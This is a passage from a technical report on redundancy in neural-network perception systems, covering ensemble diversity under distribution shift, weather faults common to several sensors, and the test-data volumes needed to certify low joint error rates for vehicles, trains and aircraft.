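Agreement also doesn't reveal a mistake that both channels make in the same way. Two networks that have both learned to classify a collage by its digit will keep agreeing when the digit becomes misleading. The full pattern also doesn't apply beyond neural networks. For random forests, support vector machines and other conventional classifiers, accuracy in the fog test lay on the same line, but agreement followed a different one. The estimate would therefore be unreliable for a train whose second channel uses conventional image processing.

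*Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) makes several variants of one trained network by randomly disturbing a hidden layer, then adjusts the next layer so that the variants agree on familiar data. The adjustment does not make them agree on unfamiliar data, so their disagreement indicates that the input is new. This takes much less computation and storage than training and keeping separate networks. But the variants come from the same weights, and they are better suited to detecting when one channel may be unreliable than to serving as a second channel.

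### Deep ensembles, then and now

Deep ensembles, which average networks trained separately from different starting weights, are the usual standard for robustness. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) cites studies from 2019, 2021 and 2023 that consistently found large gaps between performance on familiar data and on shifted data. The more recent measurements also show large gaps.

ImageNet-C contains the ImageNet test photographs with fifteen kinds of synthetic damage (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), each at five levels of severity. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) compares a deep ensemble with ensembles that use fewer computing resources and whose members are not fully separate networks. Two of these are packed ensembles, which fit several small members into one network, and LoRA ensembles, whose members share one large network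 and differ only in small sets of added weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Severity | Deep ensemble | Packed ensemble | LoRA ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1 | 68.1 | 70.3 |
| 2 | 66.6 | 60.2 | 63.1 |
| 3 | 60.4 | 52.9 | 56.3 |
| 4 | 49.5 | 41.2 | 44.9 |
| 5 | 36.0 | 28.8 | 31.8 |

The deep ensemble loses half its accuracy between the mildest and the worst corruption, but its lead grows from 5.0 to 7.2 points over the packed ensemble and from 2.8 to 4.2 over the LoRA ensemble. This is modest evidence that the benefit of separate networks survives corruption, but it could also mean only that the members of the other two ensembles are weaker. Results on small photographs are similar. At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports about 57.5% accuracy for an ensemble of ResNet-18s, which is still higher than a single network's.

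*Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* found that, for a convolutional network trained from scratch, four members sharing most of their weights were more accurate than a deep ensemble of separate networks at every severity of image damage. The deep ensemble's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, passed 16 percentage points on the damaged CIFAR-100 photographs, while the shared-weight ensemble's stayed near 5 to 6. With a transformer pretrained on other images, the deep ensemble's calibration error on ImageNet-C was only about 1 to 2 points, while a single network's rose from 4 to 10. Calibration matters to any voter that averages probabilities or picks the most confident channel, and these results suggest that developers should check it on damaged images for the networks they use.

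*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested ensembles of five networks that make predictions about the nodes of a graph, such as the users in a network of contacts. The ensembles estimated uncertainty little better than a single network did, both on familiar data and on parts of the graph whose local structure differed from the training data.

*ST-LoRA* (2026) comes closest to testing a designed source of difference. It compares two kinds of ensembles, both made of networks that mark plants in farm images. One kind relied only on changes in the learning rate to make its members' training differ. The other also used data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), and it was more robust and better calibrated as the images became more distorted. However, augmentation normally also makes each network more robust on its own, so the result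 does not show how much of the improvement came from differences between the members.

Yunis's 2026 test of NCL on language models, described earlier, also measures its performance under distribution shift, because the models were trained on stories and tested on Wikipedia text, which shares much of the stories' vocabulary but covers different topics. The ordinary ensemble had a loss of 7.68. NCL gave 7.69 with either of two measures of the difference between whole predictions, and 7.66 when it pushed apart only the probabilities of the correct word. Each figure has an uncertainty of 0.01 to 0.02. Weighting the models differently for each word gave 7.69 when the weights depended on each model's uncertainty, and 7.67 when they depended on how far its prediction lay from the ensemble's.

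The same experiments were more favourable to differences that arise by chance, which helped more on the shifted data than on the original. Six small language models together did better on the Wikipedia text than one larger model that needed a similar amount of computation, but slightly worse on the stories. In the CIFAR-100 test, the ordinary ensemble scored 29.8%, against 25.1% for one network four times as wide.

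Another approach is to keep the networks fixed and change how much each one counts. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* chooses the weights for stable performance when class frequencies change. In its tests, the weighted combination held up better than the individual networks and several standard ways of combining them, especially under severe shifts. Such weights can favour whichever channel still works, but there is no such channel on an input that all of them get wrong.

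### Weather and dirt on several sensors at once

In the fog example, replacing one camera with a different type of sensor reduces joint errors more than any method that keeps both cameras. Suppose the replacement is a radar channel that is wrong on 1% of inputs in any weather, which makes it ten times worse than the camera in clear air. With 30% fog, the joint error rate is about 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0006, a twentieth of the 0.012 for two cameras, because fog affects only one of the channels.

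So the important fact about a disturbance is how many sensors it strikes together. Possenti and colleagues classify the faults of cameras, lidar and radar by cause, and list which sensors each one affects:

- Rain, snow and ice, airborne dust and smoke, and mud or insects on the cover affect all three.
- Fog affects camera and lidar.
- Signals from other vehicles' sensors can disturb lidar and radar.
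- Wet asphalt, which swallows laser pulses, affects only lidar.

Being on the list does not mean that a sensor stops working, and radar in particular copes well with rain.

Suppose that it snows on 5% of the images, and that snow on the sensor covers makes the camera and the radar each wrong on 20% of those images, independently. With fog on 30% of the images and clear air on the rest, the joint error rate is about 0.0026, and snow accounts for roughly three quarters of it. Even if the two sensors fail on different inputs in most weather, their joint error rate can depend mainly on the weather that degrades both.

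Corrosion, water inside the housing and software crashes can affect any of the three sensors, but with separate housings and software they need not happen at the same moment, whereas weather affects all three at once. Two safety standards for cars make the same distinction. ISO 26262 covers faults in the electronics, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a working system is not good enough for its surroundings, as when snow covers a lens. An argument for redundancy that assumes rare, unrelated hardware faults does not apply to the hazards in ISO 21448.

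Several benchmarks deliberately corrupt sensor data. Possenti and colleagues review one that tests 3D object detectors on 27 synthetic corruptions, including weather, sensor noise and misalignment, some of which affect camera and lidar data together. They also review Robo3D, which corrupts only lidar data. The FADE test framework injects camera and lidar faults that stem from the same environmental condition. The harshest test is to remove a sensor altogether. The earlier comparison of camera–lidar fusion found that fused detectors of the time detected nothing without lidar points.

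Possenti and colleagues judge that existing work considers compound faults only marginally. Their toolkit can add 94 kinds of fault to recorded data (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar) at four levels of severity, in bursts of consecutive frames. They illustrate it on recordings from the Boreas driving dataset but don't measure how many objects a detector misses in the altered data.

A developer could use such a toolkit to count joint misses by running each channel separately on the same damaged recordings. The result would depend heavily on when the faults occur. If bursts of camera and lidar faults start at times drawn separately, they overlap only by chance, and the measured misses will look more independent than they would in a snowstorm. To simulate weather, the tester has to trigger faults in all affected sensors together, with a severity that suits each.

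### Which differences survive a shift

The evidence supports a different conclusion for each way of making channels differ. Most of these studies report accuracies or agreement rates, so the effect on joint errors is an inference.

| Source of difference | Under shift | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Different starting weights | Persists roughly in proportion to the errors, while the joint rate rises | Agreement on the line; lead of deep ensembles on ImageNet-C |
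| Different architectures | Persists on average but gives a smaller advantage; some designs are far more robust than others | Agreement on the line; corruption tests by Rosales and colleagues |
| Disjoint training data | Unmeasured in the split-data experiments of Gottschalk and colleagues, whose test images resembled the training images | Robustness gains from varied augmentation are only indirect evidence |
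| Separate teams | Unmeasured in the studies of human programmers, coding agents and vision-language models | A condition missing from a shared specification would probably affect all teams |
| NCL and similar losses | Mostly no benefit over ordinary ensembles | Five of six versions on corrupted photographs; language models on Wikipedia text |
| Disagreement on unlabelled data | Persists when the unlabelled images expose the misleading feature, and shrinks sharply otherwise | Tests of D-BAT and DivDis with different unlabelled images |
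| Different sensors | Should persist when a condition strikes one sensor, and shrink when it strikes all | Physical mechanisms, without joint miss rates by weather |

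## How much test data it takes to show low coincident error

Before deploying a redundant system, a developer has to show that its channels are rarely all wrong at once in service. The developer can test this directly by running all the channels on representative inputs and counting the joint errors. If the tolerable rate of joint errors is very low, this takes more inputs than anyone can label, so developers are tempted to test each channel alone and multiply the error rates.

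### Why multiplying is attractive

A system with error rate p gets n independent inputs right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, a developer needs enough error-free inputs to bring this probability down to 5%. That takes

n ≈ −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p.

For other confidence levels, α, the accepted risk of passing a system that is too unreliable, replaces 0.05. Showing a joint error rate below 10⁻⁸ with 95% confidence requires about 300 million test inputs without a joint error.

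If two channels err independently, the developer only has to show that each has an error rate below √p, here 10⁻⁴. The two tests split the accepted 5% risk equally, which raises the factor from 3 to 3.7. That takes about 37,000 inputs per channel, or 74,000 in all.

These numbers are minimums because they assume that testing finds no errors. A single error raises the required sample size from 3/p to about 4.7/p. Even a system whose true error rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of passing the direct test.

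### Fifteen billion kilometres of labelled images

Gottschalk and colleagues applied this calculation to driving. Traffic in Germany killed 3,046 people in 2019, or one for every 250 million kilometres driven. At one frame every ten metres, far enough apart to avoid near-copies, that is 25 billion frames per death. Showing this rate with statistical confidence takes three times as many frames. They assume that people will want automated cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers, and that perception errors may cause at most half of the remaining deaths. These two assumptions raise the requirement twentyfold, to 1.5 trillion frames, or 15 billion kilometres of driving. Under less favourable assumptions, it is 23,000 trillion frames.

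Labelling one frame takes at least five minutes, which costs about €0.78 at the 2019 German minimum wage. Labelling the smaller total would cost €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output that year. Counting injuries instead of deaths would reduce the data needed about a hundredfold.

The table compares the direct test with tests of two separate channels, each on its own test set. The first three frame counts come from Gottschalk and colleagues, and the last two come from applying their formula to correlations reported earlier for networks with different inputs.

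| Test | Frames | Labelling cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system, tested directly | 1.5 trillion | €1.16 trillion |
| Two channels, independent errors | 52 million | €40 million |
| Two channels, ρ = 0.01 | 37 billion | €29 billion |
| Two channels, ρ = 0.24 (five views of a digit) | 0.9 trillion | €0.7 trillion |
| Two channels, ρ = 0.40 (camera and lidar) | 1.5 trillion | €1.1 trillion |

A correlation of 0.01 between the channels' errors multiplies the required test data by 700, because the joint error rate is then about ρ times the individual error rate instead of its square. At a correlation of 0.40, testing the channels separately saves almost no data.

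Even the 52 million depends on the unit used for the tolerable error rate. Gottschalk and colleagues take the square root of the rate per kilometre, 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so each channel has to complete about 260,000 kilometres without an error. Using the rate per frame would reduce the total to about 5 million frames. The length of the direct test is the same in either unit. Counting by frame assumes that an error by one channel is harmless if the other errs ten metres further on, so the larger number is safer.

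### Proving that the correlation is low

The saving is available only to a developer who can show that the correlation is low enough. For two channels, it has to be no larger than roughly √p, the error rate that each channel is allowed. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much data this takes in the best case, where the true correlation is exactly zero. An estimate from N inputs then has a standard deviation of about 1/√N. To show with 95% confidence that the correlation is below √p, N must be large enough that

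1.645/√N ≤ √p, which means N ≥ 2.7/p.

The direct test needs 3/p, so proving that the shortcut is valid takes about as much data as the shortcut was meant to save.

The calculation is approximate because it uses a normal distribution, which fits poorly when a sample of that size is expected to contain only about three joint errors. The conclusion doesn't depend on the approximation, because a dangerous pair differs from an independent one in its number of joint errors, and observing those errors takes about as many inputs as the direct test requires.

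Testing channel B only on the inputs that channel A gets wrong still takes a lot of test data. If A has an error rate of 10⁻⁴ and the joint rate has to be below 10⁻⁸, B may repeat at most one in 10,000 of A's errors. Showing this requires 30,000 errors by A, and collecting those takes 300 million inputs.

Butler and Finelli (1991) had reached the same conclusion about ordinary software thirty years earlier in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They considered three program versions that decide by majority vote, each running once a second and failing on one input in a million. If the versions fail independently, the system's failure rate is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere from 0 to about 1%.

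Their most useful example concerns versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in ten million hours. A 100-year test would then have about a 92% chance of showing no coincident failure, and the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent. They would then estimate a system failure rate about 300 times lower than the true one.

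Experiments can therefore refute independence, as Knight and Leveson's did, but cannot confirm it at very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli also considered replacing the independence assumption with a formula that predicts coincident failures from quantities that are easier to measure, but checking such a formula at those rates would require the same impossible test.

Their argument applies to failure rates below about 10⁻⁷ per hour. Many safety systems have easier targets. Littlewood and colleagues mention the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, for which the British regulator accepted a probability of failure of 10⁻³ per demand. About 3,000 representative demands without a failure would support that figure. With a target like this, the developer can test all the channels together without assuming anything about independence.

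### Claims that need less than independence

One alternative is to claim only what holds under any dependence, namely that the joint error rate cannot exceed the better channel's error rate. Applying this limit separately to each operating condition makes it tighter. In the earlier example of a camera and a radar, the radar's error rate of 1% in any weather limits the joint rate to 1%. If 5% of the images show fog, taking the better channel in each condition (the camera in clear air, at 0.1%, and the radar in fog) gives

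0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0015,

about seven times lower. The developer needs only the individual error rates in each condition, which a few thousand images can show, and the share of each condition in use. But the bound can never fall below the best channel's error rate in the most common conditions, so it cannot support a claim of 10⁻⁸ for two channels of ordinary reliability.

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby proposed a different argument for a pair in which one channel is complex and the other is simple enough that it may contain no faults. Suppose the complex channel fails on one input in 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that the simple one is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on some input. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Hard inputs make two ordinary channels fail together, but whether a channel is perfect does not vary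 from input to input. The product of the two probabilities is therefore an upper bound on the system's failure rate, in this case one in a million.

The 1% is the weak point of the argument because it comes from a judgement about how well engineers have verified the simple channel, and the same misunderstanding of the task may affect both that judgement and the complex channel. Nobody could plausibly call a neural network that recognises obstacles perfect, so the argument gives little help with two perception networks. It suits a system in which a network plans a trajectory and a short, formally verified program checks it against fixed limits.

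Developers can also test where joint errors are most likely. If fog makes up 1% of operation and causes almost all joint errors, they can show an overall joint error rate of 10⁻⁸ by showing a rate of 10⁻⁶ in fog. This takes 3 million foggy images, compared with 300 million mixed ones. Exposing a bad pair takes far fewer. In the earlier two-camera example, both channels were wrong on 4% of foggy images, which a few hundred such images would reveal.

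They are weaker as proof of safety, because the developer still has to show that joint errors are rare in the other 99% of operation. For this reason, Gottschalk and colleagues kept frames that look harmless. Fatal accidents involving autopilots have happened in situations that people would have considered safe.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448 likewise requires car makers to provide evidence about both the hazardous scenarios they have identified and those still unknown, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025). For the unknown scenarios, the standard recommends exploration on real roads and long tests with fleets of cars.

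The standard's example is an automatic emergency brake that might brake without reason. It derives a tolerable rate from the distance that human drivers cover between rear-end collisions, then converts that rate into a test distance. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways of shortening such tests and found that all had missing links or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace test driving. For cars that drive themselves under limited conditions, a draft technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, suggests about as much test driving as for today's driver assistance. Deriving the distance from the tolerable risk, as in the braking example, would make it too long to be feasible.

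ISO 26262 calls for an analysis of dependent failures, which is a search for causes that could disable both channels, such as a shared power supply. This analysis provides evidence about how the system is built but does not measure how often two working networks misread the same image.

Rail standards give even less guidance on networks. According to Gleirscher and colleagues, EN 50129 allows redundancy as an argument only against random hardware faults, which excludes the errors of a trained network. *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* notes that EN 50716, the 2023 standard for railway software, points out the challenges of machine learning but sets no detailed requirements for it.

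*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes certifying only the train's obstacle detector under the newer standards ISO 21448 and ANSI/UL 4600, and the rest of the train under conventional standards. ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, allows for errors that remain after imperfect training but sets no numerical limits, so the assessor has to find a target elsewhere.

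Aviation has the most demanding target. Catastrophic failures must not be expected during the operating life of all aircraft of one type. Engineers usually translate this as a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. A direct test at 95% confidence would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Peleska and colleagues, working in a project led by Airbus, hoped to extend their method to taxiing, take-off and landing, but in 2023 they did not yet have adequate specifications or data for these tasks.

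### The freight train's unmeasured joint error rate

The assessment by Gleirscher and colleagues, which Peleska and colleagues extend, gives the most complete numerical case in this report for a redundant obstacle detector. It concludes that a slow freight train with six camera channels, arranged as three pairs, is certifiable today. But it multiplies assumed error rates instead of using a measured joint error rate, and it relies on the pixel comparison described earlier for evidence of independence.

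That comparison uses a χ² test, which can miss a small correlation. The test statistic is the number of images times the square of the measured correlation between the channels' errors, and it must exceed 3.84 to reject independence at the usual 5% level. With a measured correlation of 0.01, this takes more than 38,000 images. With fewer images, the test would usually find no evidence of dependence, even though that correlation is enough to invalidate the calculation for driving.

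For the individual channels, Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test based on the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many random draws it takes to collect every type of coupon. They divide the obstacle images that a network recognises into classes according to how the network processes them. They draw images until every class has appeared, then calculate how many more draws would probably reveal an overlooked class of obstacles. This checks that the test images exercise the whole network, but the 3/p rule still applies. Revealing an overlooked class that contains one obstacle in a million would take about three million draws.

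The train's joint error rate would be much easier to measure than a car's. At two events a day, the limit of 10⁻⁷ misses per hour allows all six channels to miss about 1.2 obstacles in a million. Showing this directly takes about 2.5 million independent encounters with obstacles and no joint miss. One train would need 3,400 years to meet that many in service, so most would have to be staged or simulated, in conditions that match those on the line. (Many images of the same encounter count as little more than one.)

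Checking the first multiplication, within a pair, takes little test data. By the earlier figures, both channels should miss the same obstacle about 16 times in 10,000 if they err independently and about 108 times if their errors have a correlation of 0.24. A test on 10,000 obstacles would settle whether the independence assumption holds for a pair, and the project could run it before building the other four channels.

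The second multiplication, across the three pairs, is much harder to check. The calculated hazard rate is about 290 times lower than the limit, which leaves some room for dependence between the pairs. But one kind of obstacle that all six channels miss would push the rate above the limit if it made up more than about one in 830,000 obstacles.
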